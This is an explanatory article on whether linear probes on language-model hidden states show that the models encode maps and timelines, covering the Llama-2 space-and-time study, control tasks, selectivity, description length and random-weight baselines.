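# Baselines and confounds in claims that text representations encode world structure

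## What does it mean to read a map out of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The models discussed here learn from text alone. Researchers can take the numbers that such a model computes for the name "Cairo", apply a simple regression, and get values close to Cairo's latitude and longitude. The same method roughly recovers the year in which a historical figure died. Some researchers take these results as evidence that the model contains a map and a timeline, or a "world model", meaning an internal stand-in for the reality that the text describes. Others suspect that the regression itself, or some simpler property of the names, explains most of these results.

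Much of the argument is about baselines and confounds. A baseline is a score that one can reach even if the model doesn't encode the claimed structure. If the spelling of place names predicted latitude as well as the model's internal numbers do, those numbers would be weak evidence that the model encodes a map. A confound is a property that correlates with location or date and could produce the score instead.

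### From names to numbers

A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a word, a name or a sentence. The simplest kind is the static embedding, a fixed vector for each word that a program computes from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings, has 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points out that "sharp" therefore has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". For a name of several words, researchers usually average the vectors of its words, which loses their order.

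A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and at every layer each token's vector can take in information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. The layers matter for names because most names are longer than one token. Barenholtz found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, split 97% of the place and person names into more than one token, with a median of three. Before the first layer, the last token's vector reflects only the final fragment of the name, so the layers must add any information about the whole place or person.

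### The probe, step by step

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a representation. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the language model only supplies the vectors. A separate training run then fits the probe to them without changing the language model.

Suppose there are *n* place names. Researchers run each one through the model and store the hidden state of its last token at one chosen layer, a vector of *d* numbers. Stacked up, the vectors form a matrix *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns. A second matrix, *Y*, has the true latitude and longitude of each place in its two columns. The probe is a matrix of weights *W*, and its prediction for a place is a weighted sum of that place's *d* numbers, with one set of weights for latitude and another for longitude. Ridge regression picks the weights by this rule:

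$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The left-hand term is the total squared error on the training names. The right-hand term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because *d* is large, 4,096 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 for the largest, and a regression with that many free weights can fit chance patterns found only in the training names. Researchers typically choose λ by cross-validation, in which they leave out training names in turn and keep the value that gives the best predictions for the left-out names.

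Then comes the part that counts. The researchers apply the finished weights to names that played no part in the fitting, and compare the predictions with the truth. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the mean of the true values. An example with five cities outside the probe's training data shows how the score behaves. The latitudes are real, rounded to whole degrees, but the probe's predictions are made up.

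| City | True latitude | Probe's answer | Average for its continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 60 | 52 | 50.3 |
| Paris | 49 | 50 | 50.3 |
| Rome | 42 | 45 | 50.3 |
| Cairo | 30 | 24 | 14.5 |
| Nairobi | −1 | 9 | 14.5 |

The mean latitude is 36, and the squared distances from it add up to 2,186. The probe's squared errors add up to 210, so its R² is 1 − 210/2,186, or about 0.90. Despite this high score, the probe is off by 5.6 degrees on average, more than 600 kilometres, and it puts Oslo at about the latitude of London. The score is high because the cities' latitudes vary so widely that errors of this size are small by comparison.

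The last column, included for comparison, comes from a predictor that uses only a city's continent and predicts the average for the table's cities on that continent. It gives Oslo and Rome the same prediction, yet it scores 0.70. Predicting the overall mean of 36 every time scores exactly 0, and predicting 60 every time scores −1.3, because R² is negative when predictions are worse than the mean.

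### The study of Llama-2

The best-known application of this method to geography is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Wes Gurnee announced it on social media as the discovery of "a literal map of the world" inside Llama-2. New Savanna's *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces his post. Llama-2 is a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose weights Meta released in 2023. The study also included the smaller Pythia models.

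The two researchers built six datasets, three of places and three of people or events with dates. For every name, they saved the last token's hidden state at each layer, then fitted a ridge probe for each layer. The scores below are for held-out names at 60% of the network's depth.

| Dataset | Names | Target | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
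| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release year | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

How the names were chosen matters. The world places come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose English article had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, reasoning that a model would hardly know of it. They kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000, using the numbering of Wikidata entries as a measure of fame, which they admit is imperfect. The result leans toward the English-speaking world, and they noticed that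 the United Kingdom supplies far more railway stations than any other country. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state, but the model still processes "Iowa" before it gets to "County".

The scores rise smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off, and larger models do better on every dataset. Scores are lowest for New York City, which the pair attributed to the obscurity of its schools, churches and bus stations. They also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It scored slightly higher on world places (0.897 against 0.881 for the 7B model) and lower on headlines (0.467 against 0.564), which they took as strong evidence that the hidden states encode the information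 linearly. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score more than they had expected.

Using the released data, Barenholtz closely reproduced at least two of these figures with the 7B model, getting 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 in the original study. But Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw R² has no fixed meaning until one knows how well simple inputs and the best possible predictor could have scored on the same data.

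In the first version of the paper, the two researchers wrote that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the final version, published in 2024, they used the milder phrase "basic ingredients of a world model". They acknowledged that a high probe score does not imply that the model uses the information, and they looked for signs of use in individual neurons whose weights resemble the probe's. They also could not fully rule out that the model stores only a separate yes-or-no feature for membership in each country, and that the probe supplies the geometry. They left the "true extent and structure" of the representations as an open question and did not show a causal world model, meaning one that the network demonstrably uses.

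### "Correlations aren't causal, semantic models"

This question is central to a reply that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote while the study's first version was still spreading online. He did not dispute the results. He argued that something inside a network can correlate with location without representing it, and that text is bound to produce such correlations because Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. Researchers had drawn rough maps from word statistics well before large language models existed. Marcus also stressed that many North American cities appear in the Atlantic in the study's main figure.

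The cities that appear in the ocean are weaker evidence against a map than they look. A regression pulls its uncertain predictions toward the average of the training data. For an American town that average lies to the east, so a town the model barely recognises will probably land in the ocean. These errors show that the readout is imprecise, but they don't rule out location information in the hidden states. Marcus also passes on a remark from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, his co-author on an earlier book, that the supposed map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees and doesn't join the ends. This is true, but it is also weak evidence, because the experimenters chose the straight line when they gave the probe longitude as its target. A linear probe can't join the ends, whatever the hidden states are like.

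Davis's other argument is much harder to answer. If the probe puts a city in the ocean, we can ask the model how far that city is from one the probe places correctly. If the model works from these positions, its answer should carry the same error. Davis was ready to bet "very long odds" that it would not, which he argued would mean the model does not use those positions. However, the model might hold a good position that the probe reads badly, and then a correct distance would show only that the probe was wrong. Still, the test measures behaviour, which R² does not. Gurnee and Tegmark mention that in preliminary experiments their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless the models reasoned in several steps.

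Sebastian Ruder responded more favorably in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter on language technology. He found the result neat but not very surprising, given what older word vectors could already do, and he wanted the earlier methods included as baselines.

### Decoding, organisation, use

Part of the quarrel comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the information can be decoded, meaning that a simple function of the hidden states predicts where places are. Held-out R² measures this. Belinkov describes a probe's success as a correlation between a representation and a property, and the score needs a comparison before anyone can call it high or low.

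A stronger claim is that the representation is organised like the world. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines it as a pairing of internal states with outside things in which the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things. For a map, vectors of neighbouring cities would lie near each other, and those of distant cities far apart.

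A probe can decode location from representations that don't form a map, as the country features that worried Gurnee and Tegmark show. Suppose a model gives every French place the same vector, every Italian place another and every Egyptian place a third. If these vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, the distance between any two is √2. Paris is then exactly as far from Rome as from Cairo, so the arrangement doesn't reflect which countries are close together. A linear probe can nevertheless learn to assign France's average latitude to the French vector, Italy's to the Italian vector, and so on, and it could learn these values just as easily if the countries' locations were shuffled. It will do well on held-out places because they belong to countries it has already seen.

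The most ambitious claim is that the model uses the organisation when it produces text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a hidden state with two parts. One part contains a perfect world model, but the rest of the network takes its input only from the other. A probe would find the map even though it had no effect on the output. Williams also requires that a representation be used, because structural correspondences are so common that, if they were enough, nearly anything would represent nearly anything. His standard example of a correspondence that is used is the set of place cells in a rat's brain. Cells for adjacent locations tend to fire together, and in several models of route-planning the animal uses that pattern to find a short way to its goal. In a language model, evidence of use would have to come from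 interventions, in which researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes to match.

These claims can't be neatly ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, a model could use its country features to name the right currency or language without those features being arranged in any geographical order.

Williams notes that a correspondence with the world may be a by-product of a correspondence with something else that resembles the world. If a language model's hidden states are organised like the globe, the obvious candidate is the text, since that is all the model has processed. To address this concern, Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input data. They say more work is needed to establish this for Gurnee and Tegmark's geography result, since statistics about which words occur together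 may already contain the map.

A high score on held-out names, then, has several possible sources besides a map or a timeline in the model:

- The probe, which has thousands of weights and tens of thousands of labelled examples, may learn the geography from the labels.
- The architecture may be enough, if a network with random weights already turns names into vectors that a regression can exploit.
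- Spelling gives hints. A name that ends in "-shire" is rarely in Peru.
- Word associations carry regional and period vocabulary. Places in one region share words for language, culture and weather, as Barenholtz observes, and people of one era share its events.
- Fame may vary with place and date, so that a probe which picks up how often texts mention a name gets part of the answer for free.
- Group membership goes a long way, as the continent averages did for the five cities.
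- A random data split leaves close neighbours of nearly every test place among the training examples.
- The metric may flatter, since R² over a whole planet forgives errors of several hundred kilometres.

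## Could the probe have learned the map by itself?

A probe for world places is trained on tens of thousands of names paired with their true coordinates, so part of its final score may come from these labels instead of the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, if every place name had a random vector, a very large neural network could still learn the right coordinates for every name in its training data by acting as a lookup table.

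Testing on held-out names prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising each name's location, since a lookup table with entries for Cairo and Lagos has none for Nairobi. But memorised labels can still help if the test items share something with the training items, such as whole words in ordinary text. Places share less obvious features, such as a country, which a control that works for text can miss.

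### Random tags for English words

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which every word in a sentence gets one of 45 labels, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. A word like "company" appears in both training and test sentences, so a probe that memorised each word's usual tag would do well on new sentences. It could do this even if the vectors only identified the word and encoded nothing about grammar.

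To find out how well a probe can do this, the two researchers built a control task. Each distinct word, or word type, receives a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Company" might be an adverb throughout. The random tags have roughly the same overall frequencies as the real ones, but English grammar is no help in predicting them, so the probe has to identify the word and recall its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

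$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

The vectors in this table come from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Accuracies are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
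| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are practically tied on real tags, but the large network also scores 92.8% on random tags. It could therefore have done very well on the real task by memorising words, so its extra tenth of a point is poor evidence that ELMo encodes something the linear probe missed. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units hardly changed its score on real tags but lowered its score on random tags by 12 points. With dropout, a popular training method that randomly switches off inputs and units to discourage overfitting, the network still scored 93.4% on random tags. The ordinary linear probe also memorises, scoring 71% on random tags.

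The network and the linear probe also made different mistakes. The network often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined two separate clues, the final "s" and the signs of a proper noun, into a judgement that isn't in ELMo's vectors.

### Places occur only once

The control task depends on the same words appearing in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang point out that the control score can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training text, apart from lucky guesses on the rest. In newspaper English that share is large. In a dataset of places it is zero, because each place occurs only once, in either the training data or the test data. If researchers shuffle the coordinates, giving Cairo those of Lima, for example, a probe with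 enough weights may memorise every training pair, but nothing it memorises will apply to the test names.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to the score. Suppose the probe's predictions *ŷ* for the test names are unrelated to the shuffled values *y* but have the same mean. The average squared error is then the variance of the values plus the variance of the predictions, so

$$R^2_{\text{control}} \approx 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

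Given shuffled labels, a ridge probe with a well-chosen penalty predicts roughly the mean for every name and scores about 0, so its selectivity is about equal to its raw score. A badly overfitted probe makes scattered predictions and scores below 0. If the predictions' standard deviation is half that of the true values, the control R² is −0.25, and a raw score of 0.80 becomes a selectivity of 1.05. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines selectivity for regressions the same way, as held-out R² minus control R². On place names with shuffled coordinates, this measure would reward overfitting, which is the opposite of its purpose.

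Something very like this happened in the closest predecessor of the Llama-2 study. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and represented them with vectors from five language models and from Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings. On 80% of the cities they trained two probes: a lasso, which is another penalised linear regression, and a neural network with 100 hidden units. For the control they shuffled the coordinates, repeated the whole procedure and averaged the errors over ten shuffles. Their score is probe error reduction (PER):

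$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{probing task error}}{\text{control task error}}$$

For coordinates, the error is the mean distance in kilometres between the predicted and true locations. PER would become R² if it used squared error instead of distance and replaced the shuffled probe with one that always predicts the mean.

| Vectors | Lasso: error | Lasso: control | Lasso: PER | Network: error | Network: control | Network: PER |
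|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 6,870 | 0.498 | 2,612 | 7,825 | 0.666 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 6,920 | 0.454 | 4,195 | 8,057 | 0.479 |
| BERT, large | 3,077 | 6,911 | 0.555 | 3,315 | 7,997 | 0.585 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 7,070 | 0.364 | 4,613 | 8,011 | 0.424 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 6,894 | 0.398 | 4,278 | 8,007 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 | 6,903 | 0.466 | 3,876 | 8,029 | 0.517 |

For all five language models, the network has larger errors than the lasso (415 km larger with BERT) but a better PER. Its PER is better because its control errors are also larger. On shuffled coordinates, the network misses by about 8,000 km and the lasso by about 6,900 km, presumably because the lasso falls back on one central location while the network scatters its guesses. PER therefore can't be used to choose between probes, but it still works for comparing models under one probe, because each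 probe's control errors barely vary across models. Liétard and colleagues described the predictions as "relatively accurate continent-wise, but not precise".

They also trained a probe to predict, from the vectors of two countries, whether the countries share a border. It was right 81–87% of the time, against 49–52% for the shuffled control, which gives selectivities between 0.30 and 0.37. The control performs at chance here, so selectivity is roughly accuracy minus one half. Each country can appear in many pairs, so a probe could learn that China has many neighbours and Iceland has none. Shuffling the labels across pairs removes that shortcut along with every other pattern, so the control can't show how much the probe relied on it.

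Researchers now also use control tasks outside the conditions that made them informative. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs and omits the requirement that a recurring item keep the same label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained its control probes on labels shuffled across whole sequences. On a task with two equally likely answers, mean control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This control is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but selectivity is again only accuracy minus chance.

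Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did not run the control in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They trained probes to count how often a letter occurs in a word, and they say that keeping the training and test words separate already prevents memorisation. That is true for individual words, but the split doesn't stop a probe from learning regularities that many words share.

Random labels are still useful for catching errors when the metric, unlike R², has a high floor. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), neural probes for the colour of objects had the right answer among their top ten predictions at least 82% of the time in all six models, but the control probes did as well or better.

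A better control for places would preserve whatever the training and test items have in common. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build one. Its probes predict success or failure from a hidden state. Since the success rate varies with the state's position, a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained some control probes on random labels, with the same label for every state at a position, and others on real labels shuffled within each position. The main probes outscored even the within-position shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

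Researchers could treat countries as the positions and move each one, with all its places, to a random spot on the globe. A high held-out score would show that the probe can learn a geography from labels alone, as it could with the right-angled country vectors described earlier. They could instead shuffle coordinates only among places in the same country. The gap between that control and the real score would measure how much the probe gets right within countries.

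### Should the probe be weak at all?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested that assumption on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. If it held, replacing GPT-2's trained weights with random ones would not change accuracy on the control task, but a neural probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. They also tested their own method, which trains a sequence of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. Its control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. On the trained model, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three they compared (19.8 points, against 24.4 for the neural probe and 40.8 for a linear one), although it also learned least from the random network.

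The objection is correct, but selectivity is still useful. A probe can only memorise tags for words it can tell apart, and some representations make words easier to tell apart than others. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with the second, and they suggested that this was because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Because selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, it's a bad way to rank probing methods.

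Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, go further and reject the idea of holding the probe back. For them probing means estimating the mutual information I(*T*;*R*), the number of bits by which a representation *R* reduces uncertainty about a property *T*. Any actual probe gives at best a lower bound on this, so a deliberately weak probe just gives a worse estimate. Instead of random labels they use a control function **c**, which turns *R* into a poorer version of itself. Processing can lose information but never add it:

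$$I(T;R) \geq I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

One control function replaces a word's vector in context with a fixed vector for that word. The difference between the probe's results with the two kinds of vector is what the context contributes.

The same inequality applies to the hidden state, because the model computes it from the place name. The hidden state for "Cairo" can't contain more bits of information about Cairo's location than the five letters do, since a perfect probe with a built-in atlas could go straight from the letters to the coordinates. The argument about maps therefore depends on whether the model makes location easy to read, and that depends on the probe.

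A reply from the same year, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. That narrows the dispute, but it doesn't make the shuffle a useful control for places, because random vectors for the names would give a held-out score of about zero, just as random coordinates do.

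Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measure how hard the labels are to learn from the vectors. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have all the vectors, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. The sender can do this in batches. The first batch is small and sent uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender then encodes the next batch using the probe's predictions, which takes fewer bits when the predictions are good. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels are sent. The description length is the total number of bits, which is small only if the probe does well after few examples. Voita and Titov found this measure more stable and informative than the usual probe scores.

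Description length also suits place names better than shuffling does, because it doesn't need names to repeat. If a representation identifies countries but doesn't encode where they lie relative to one another, the probe can't place anything in Peru until it has been given the coordinates of a Peruvian name. If the vectors already lay in map order, the probe could roughly locate Peru from names in Ecuador and Chile. Without that order it needs more labels, which makes its description length longer.

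### Fewer weights, then none

Gurnee and Tegmark accept that their linear probes have enough weights for "substantial memorization", but they also compared them with larger neural probes. For places in the 7B model, the neural probe has more than a million weights and the linear one about 8,200. If capacity produced the scores, a hundredfold increase should have raised them. Across three models and six datasets, the neural probe scored higher in nine of the 18 comparisons, and never by more than 0.02. This shows that extra capacity doesn't help, but not whether the linear probe already has too much.

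Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also cut the linear probe's weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by restricting it to the top *k* principal components. Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. The restricted probe has only *k* weights per coordinate, and because the components are computed without using the coordinates, it can't search thousands of low-variance directions for one that happens to fit. As they added components back, the rank correlation between predictions and truth rose much faster than R². They concluded that the top dozen or so components already contain the order of places and dates, and that the probe needs the other weights to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees and years. That reading is reasonable, but a probe that only sorted places by continent would also get much of the order right and so achieve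 a fairly high rank correlation.

Barenholtz reports firmer numbers for a probe given only the top 300 components of Llama-2-7B's hidden states. Its R² was 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both on the full 4,096 dimensions. For year of death, it was 0.76, compared with 0.78. With roughly 30,000 training names, an ordinary regression on 300 columns of noise would explain about 1% of the variance in the training data and none in the test data, so the probe couldn't have reached 0.86 by memorizing individual names.

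The probe could, however, have learned where countries are. Barenholtz's test places fall under 273 country labels, and the probe's 300 weights are enough to store one latitude for each.

There is a theoretical reason why a limited number of components can approximate a coordinate well. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, consider an idealised text in which the chance that two place names occur together depends only on the distance between the places. The leading components of the resulting word vectors are then long waves across the map, and later components are shorter ones. A linear probe combines these waves to approximate a coordinate, much as a few sine waves approximate a ramp. With *r* components and *D* dimensions, the remaining squared error is proportional to $r^{-1/D}$, so halving it takes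 twice as many components for a timeline ($D = 1$) and four times as many for a map ($D = 2$).

Their experiment on word vectors for years also shows that excess capacity is most harmful when the number of components equals the number of training items. At that point, the training error vanished and the test error peaked. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes are far from that point, with several training names for every weight. Liétard and colleagues' country probes had up to 1,024 inputs and only about 200 training countries, so they depended heavily on the penalty.

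Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, fit no weights at all. They choose a few pairs of seed texts from opposite ends of a dimension, subtract one vector from the other within each pair, and add up the differences to get an axis *d*. Any other text, with vector *c*, gets as its score the cosine of the angle between *c* and that axis:

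$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - q_k), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\|c\|\,\|d\|}$$

They applied this to the output vectors of a Google embedding model, using the names of well-known places and two seed pairs per axis. The scores correlated with latitude at *r* = 0.80 and with longitude at *r* = 0.94. Squared, these are 0.63 and 0.89, the R² values for the best linear fit from scores to degrees.

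A method can't learn where all the other places are, or build a table of country positions, from four labelled places. If country vectors were at right angles to one another, a place outside the seeds' own countries would have a cosine of zero with the axis, and its score would contain no information about its position. So some of the arrangement must already be in the vectors, at least in this model and for famous places.

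For time, the team tested whether an arbitrary axis could order days as well as one based on dates. They averaged the vectors of a newspaper's world stories for each day from May 2020 to October 2025, picked seed days at random, and assigned them to the "early" and "late" ends either by date or arbitrarily. The axes based on dates ordered the other days significantly better. But they worked only for days between their seeds, and the team concluded that the axis follows drifting news topics rather than time itself.

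Using seeds also means someone has to choose them, and two landmarks on opposite sides of the world differ in language, history and much else besides longitude. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York. The team suggests this may be because it has so many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. In a second dataset, they divided the globe into three stretches of longitude. The correlation was 0.93 for the stretch from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, and they take this as a hint that the model joins the two ends of the longitude scale. However, the texts in that dataset gave the country as well as the city, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the order may come largely from the country names.

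## What does a model with random weights score?

Instead of shuffling the coordinates, researchers can keep them and remove everything the model has learned. They build a network with the same layers and widths, give it random weights, run the place names through it and fit the usual probe to the resulting vectors. This network has not been trained on any text, so whatever its vectors contribute to the score comes from the names and the architecture.

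Several baselines go by the name "random", and they leave different things in place.

| Baseline | What the probe can still use | What a trained model's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| An independent random vector for each whole name | Nothing that names have in common | Everything in the vectors, spelling included |
| A transformer with all its weights random | Which tokens the name contains | What training added |
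| Random layers over trained token embeddings | The tokens, plus what training stored in each token's starting vector | What the trained layers added |
| A checkpoint from early in training | Whatever the model has learned by then | What later training added |

Independent vectors score about zero, and nearly any model will beat that, if only because names from the same country tend to be spelled similarly.

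### Why an untrained network helps the probe

A network with random weights is random only once. After that it is a fixed function, and it gives the token "shire" the same starting vector in every name that contains it. Names that share word pieces therefore get similar vectors, and a ridge probe works entirely through such similarities. Let $h_i$ be the vector of training name *i* and $h$ the vector of a new name, both measured from the average training vector. The probe's prediction is then

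$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \sum_i \alpha_i \,(h \cdot h_i), \qquad \alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}(y - \bar{y})$$

where *K* is the table of dot products between training names. The training names that most resemble the new name have the most influence on its predicted latitude.

Suppose every token has a random unit vector in *d* dimensions, and a name's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. Two three-token names that share one token have a cosine similarity of about 1/3. Two names that share no tokens have a similarity near zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions. The similarity from one shared token is about nine times that standard deviation, so the probe can learn that names with "shire" in them are in England, in effect by running a regression on which tokens each name contains.

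A transformer's random layers keep much of the information that an average of its token vectors would, although they do more than average them. When the weights are small and random, as they are at the start of training, attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, and each token's own vector passes from layer to layer. The last token's hidden state therefore mostly reflects that token, with a weaker mixture of the earlier ones.

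Natural-language researchers have known for years that such vectors are useful. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) put three random encoders on top of trained word embeddings: a plain random projection and two recurrent networks with random weights. They got "surprisingly good results" on sentence classification and proposed the random encoders as baselines for future work. Their result belongs in the table's third row because the word embeddings were trained.

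*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) draws on a classical result about random features, which is that a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input from a random network if the network is wide enough. In the paper's simulation, the network received a pair of coordinates scrambled into 256 random waves, and the probe had to recover the coordinates. On untrained networks, the probe's R² rose to about 1 by a width of roughly 100 units.

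They then tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawn scenes of people and animals whose positions they had set. From the trained model's summary vector of 768 numbers, a probe recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88. On a copy with random weights it scored 0.33, but much of the difference came from the ridge penalty. Both probes used the same fixed λ, which penalized the random network's probe more because its vectors varied less. (Halving the length of every vector has the same effect on a ridge probe as quadrupling λ.) With λ chosen by cross-validation, the random network reached 0.66. Anyone who runs this baseline on place names has to choose λ separately for it, or the comparison will favor the trained model.

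Kutluozen and colleagues separated the two networks better by running the regression backwards, predicting the vectors from the positions. The positions accounted for 18% of the vectors' variance in the trained model and 2% in the random one. The method failed on two standard image benchmarks, where the trained network had a lower backward score than its random copy even though the trained network was easier to decode. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest using the method for probes of space and time as well.

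Images suit random networks because an object's position is already in the pixels, and the image changes as the object moves. A place's location, however, is not a smooth function of its name. Austria and Australia, for example, differ by two letters but lie on opposite sides of the world. So the theorem gives no reason to expect anything close to 0.66 from an untrained network that has only names to work with.

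An untrained network has nevertheless produced a world map, largely because its inputs included coordinates. In *Position*, a paper against inflated claims about AI, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) took the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data that belong to the ten top-ranked football nations. They passed data on these places, including coordinates blurred by a few degrees of noise, through a small untrained network. A ridge probe on its activations gave a rough but recognisable map. This shows that a random layer preserves much of what it receives. Altmeyer and colleagues see a parallel with Llama-2, whose training text very probably contained coordinates. But Llama-2 receives only a name when researchers probe it, so it has to recover any coordinates from its weights, where an untrained network has none stored.

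### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's token vectors. For every layer and every principal component, they tested whether the values correlated with the reviewer's verdict. Many combinations passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, as about one in twenty will by chance. The researchers left out the correction for multiple comparisons to show what a careless analysis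 returns, and they call this the easy case because the correction removes these false positives. A probe trained on the same random network also predicted the verdict better than guessing.

A probe that predicts a review's sentiment from a BERT with random weights may well have found a real clue, unlike the brain scan of a dead salmon, which took in nothing from the photographs it was shown. The random BERT still receives the words of the review, and "awful" has the same starting vector in every review. But it would be a mistake to credit BERT's training with that clue.

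For that problem the paper proposes a hypothesis test. Researchers compute the probe's score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, then repeat the whole procedure on *B* randomised networks. The *p*-value is the share of networks, with the trained one included in the count, that score at least as well:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

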